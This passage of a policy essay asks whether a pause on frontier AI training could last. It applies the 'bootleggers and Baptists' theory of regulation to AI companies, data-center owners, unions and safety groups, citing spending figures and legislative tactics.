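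Companies can also hire the people a movement depends on. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 and predicts that an outside evaluator working inside the company for a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. Losing even one person would hurt an activist group with a staff of three.

New evidence could give these groups a more honest reason to stop supporting a pause. If researchers showed that more capable models were safe, people who had wanted a pause only for safety would no longer need one.

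### Bootleggers and Baptists

Committed believers may not be enough to sustain a long pause. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes an alliance behind laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers because they can sell illegal alcohol while the legal shops are shut. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had noticed while reviewing regulations that industries sometimes feared losing costly rules because the rules protected them from competitors.

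Yandle later made the stronger claim, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, that durable social regulation develops when both a moral group and a group that profits demand it. The moral group gives politicians a respectable reason to act, while the group that profits spends some of its gains on politics. The moral group also watches for violations, which gives the other group free help with enforcement.

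His best parallel for a pause is a limit on logging. In the early 1990s, environmentalists got habitat protected for the northern spotted owl when new rules closed more than five million acres of federal forest. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the shortage drove up lumber prices, so it got more for the trees it owned elsewhere. Its earnings for the first quarter of 1992 rose 81% to $86.6 million.

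Most of the earlier moratoria fit the theory. Tourist businesses gained from the drilling ban, and supermarkets gained from avoiding GM food. Churches and large crowds supported the nuclear freeze, but hardly anyone stood to profit from it, and it faded within five years. The 1963 test ban doesn't fit as well, since it has lasted without an obvious industry behind it. The theory is also easy to confirm after the fact, because somebody profits from almost any rule. And a ban can be short-lived even when people profit from it. National Prohibition had both bootleggers who profited and Baptists who supported it on moral grounds, yet the United States repealed it after less than 14 years.

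For AI, the Baptists are easy to identify. Creative unions could be the bootleggers of a pause that limited deployment, since Yandle thought that industry and labor both want regulators to protect them from technological change. Under a training-only pause, the most discussed candidates for bootleggers are the AI companies.

### Whether leading AI companies would profit

Like Dickinson, the free-market think tank R Street Institute expects AI regulation to favor large developers. It applies Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, with sincere safety advocates as the Baptists. Karpf similarly objects that Amodei's earlier proposals for slowing AI would all help Anthropic. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares restricting open-source models to drug companies designing an approval process that keeps out generics.

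The leading companies moved toward a slowdown in 2026. In June, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if its main competitors verifiably did the same. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development in September. They may also need a law to stop together. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts could treat a pause agreed among competitors as an illegal restriction on output, but companies obeying a statute would have little to fear from antitrust law. A critic could object that a cartel would want just such a legal limit on output.

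A halt would certainly save money. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* estimates that Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and $9.7 billion of expenses in 2025, including $4.1 billion for training. Without the training, its loss would have been

$9.7 billion – $4.1 billion – $4.5 billion = $1.1 billion

instead of $5.2 billion. Anthropic has grown enormously since then, and Karpf reports two consecutive profitable quarters. Existing models would also earn money for longer. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* found that OpenAI probably didn't recover the cost of developing GPT-5 in the four months before it was replaced.

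But investors paid for growth. Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Even if a pause eliminated all of that spending, the annual saving would be less than 3% of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation at listing. The actual saving would be smaller, because Anthropic would still need computers to serve its customers.

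The leader's advantage would also fade. A pause on training models more capable than existing ones would let everyone else train models as capable as the leader's. Dubach notes in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that limits on training could let AI companies harvest profits, but open-source competitors shorten how long an expensive model can command a high price. If followers caught up within two years, the leader would spend the rest of a ten-year pause selling much the same product as everyone else. It might profit from a short pause, but it would have good reason to want a long one to end.

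Companies that already own data centers could be more durable bootleggers. Under a building ban they would resemble Weyerhaeuser, able to charge more for their computers because nobody could add to the supply. The ban would have to exempt existing buildings, and Yandle treats such "grandfather clauses" as a clue that someone is profiting from a rule. However, the companies with the most data centers are also trying hardest to build more, so they seem to expect greater profits from growth than from scarcity.

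AI companies' actions so far aren't enough to establish their motives. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The company also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Reuters, cited in Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Investors evidently didn't expect these steps to do much damage, but that is little evidence of how they would react to a halt lasting years.

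OpenAI's leaders want limits on superintelligence but also write in *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI." AI companies insisted in 2023 that they were "pro-regulation" but later reversed course, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. The charge of profiteering, like Dickinson's worry about incumbents, fits licensing much better than a long pause.

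### Partners who never endorse a pause

Supporters of a broad coalition can reply that partners don't have to want a pause to help sustain it. Local opponents of data centers and the musicians and governors who fought the ban on state AI laws have been useful without sharing safety groups' fear of extinction. Every fight over copyright or electricity bills takes up some of the industry's time and political goodwill, and a senator who has already voted against AI companies may find it easier to do so again.

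This help would be more useful for defending a pause than for passing one. The Senate's 60-vote rule makes a pause hard to pass, but it would also let 41 senators block a repeal, as long as the law has no expiry date. To keep the help of partners who aren't persuaded that AI might kill everyone, supporters would only have to make repeal threaten something each partner valued, for example by putting the training limit and the protections for actors and workers in one law.

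*Taxi Driver*, a blog post, warns against treating people who might support some narrow regulation as though they had agreed on a common policy. Industry could split such a coalition with a bill that repealed only the training limit and kept the actors' protections. Senator Cruz's failed 2025 deal with Senator Blackburn was a similar bargain, and a better-drafted version might have kept her vote. Supporters could make the provisions harder to separate by having one agency enforce all of them, since cutting its budget would then hurt actors as well as people worried about extinction.
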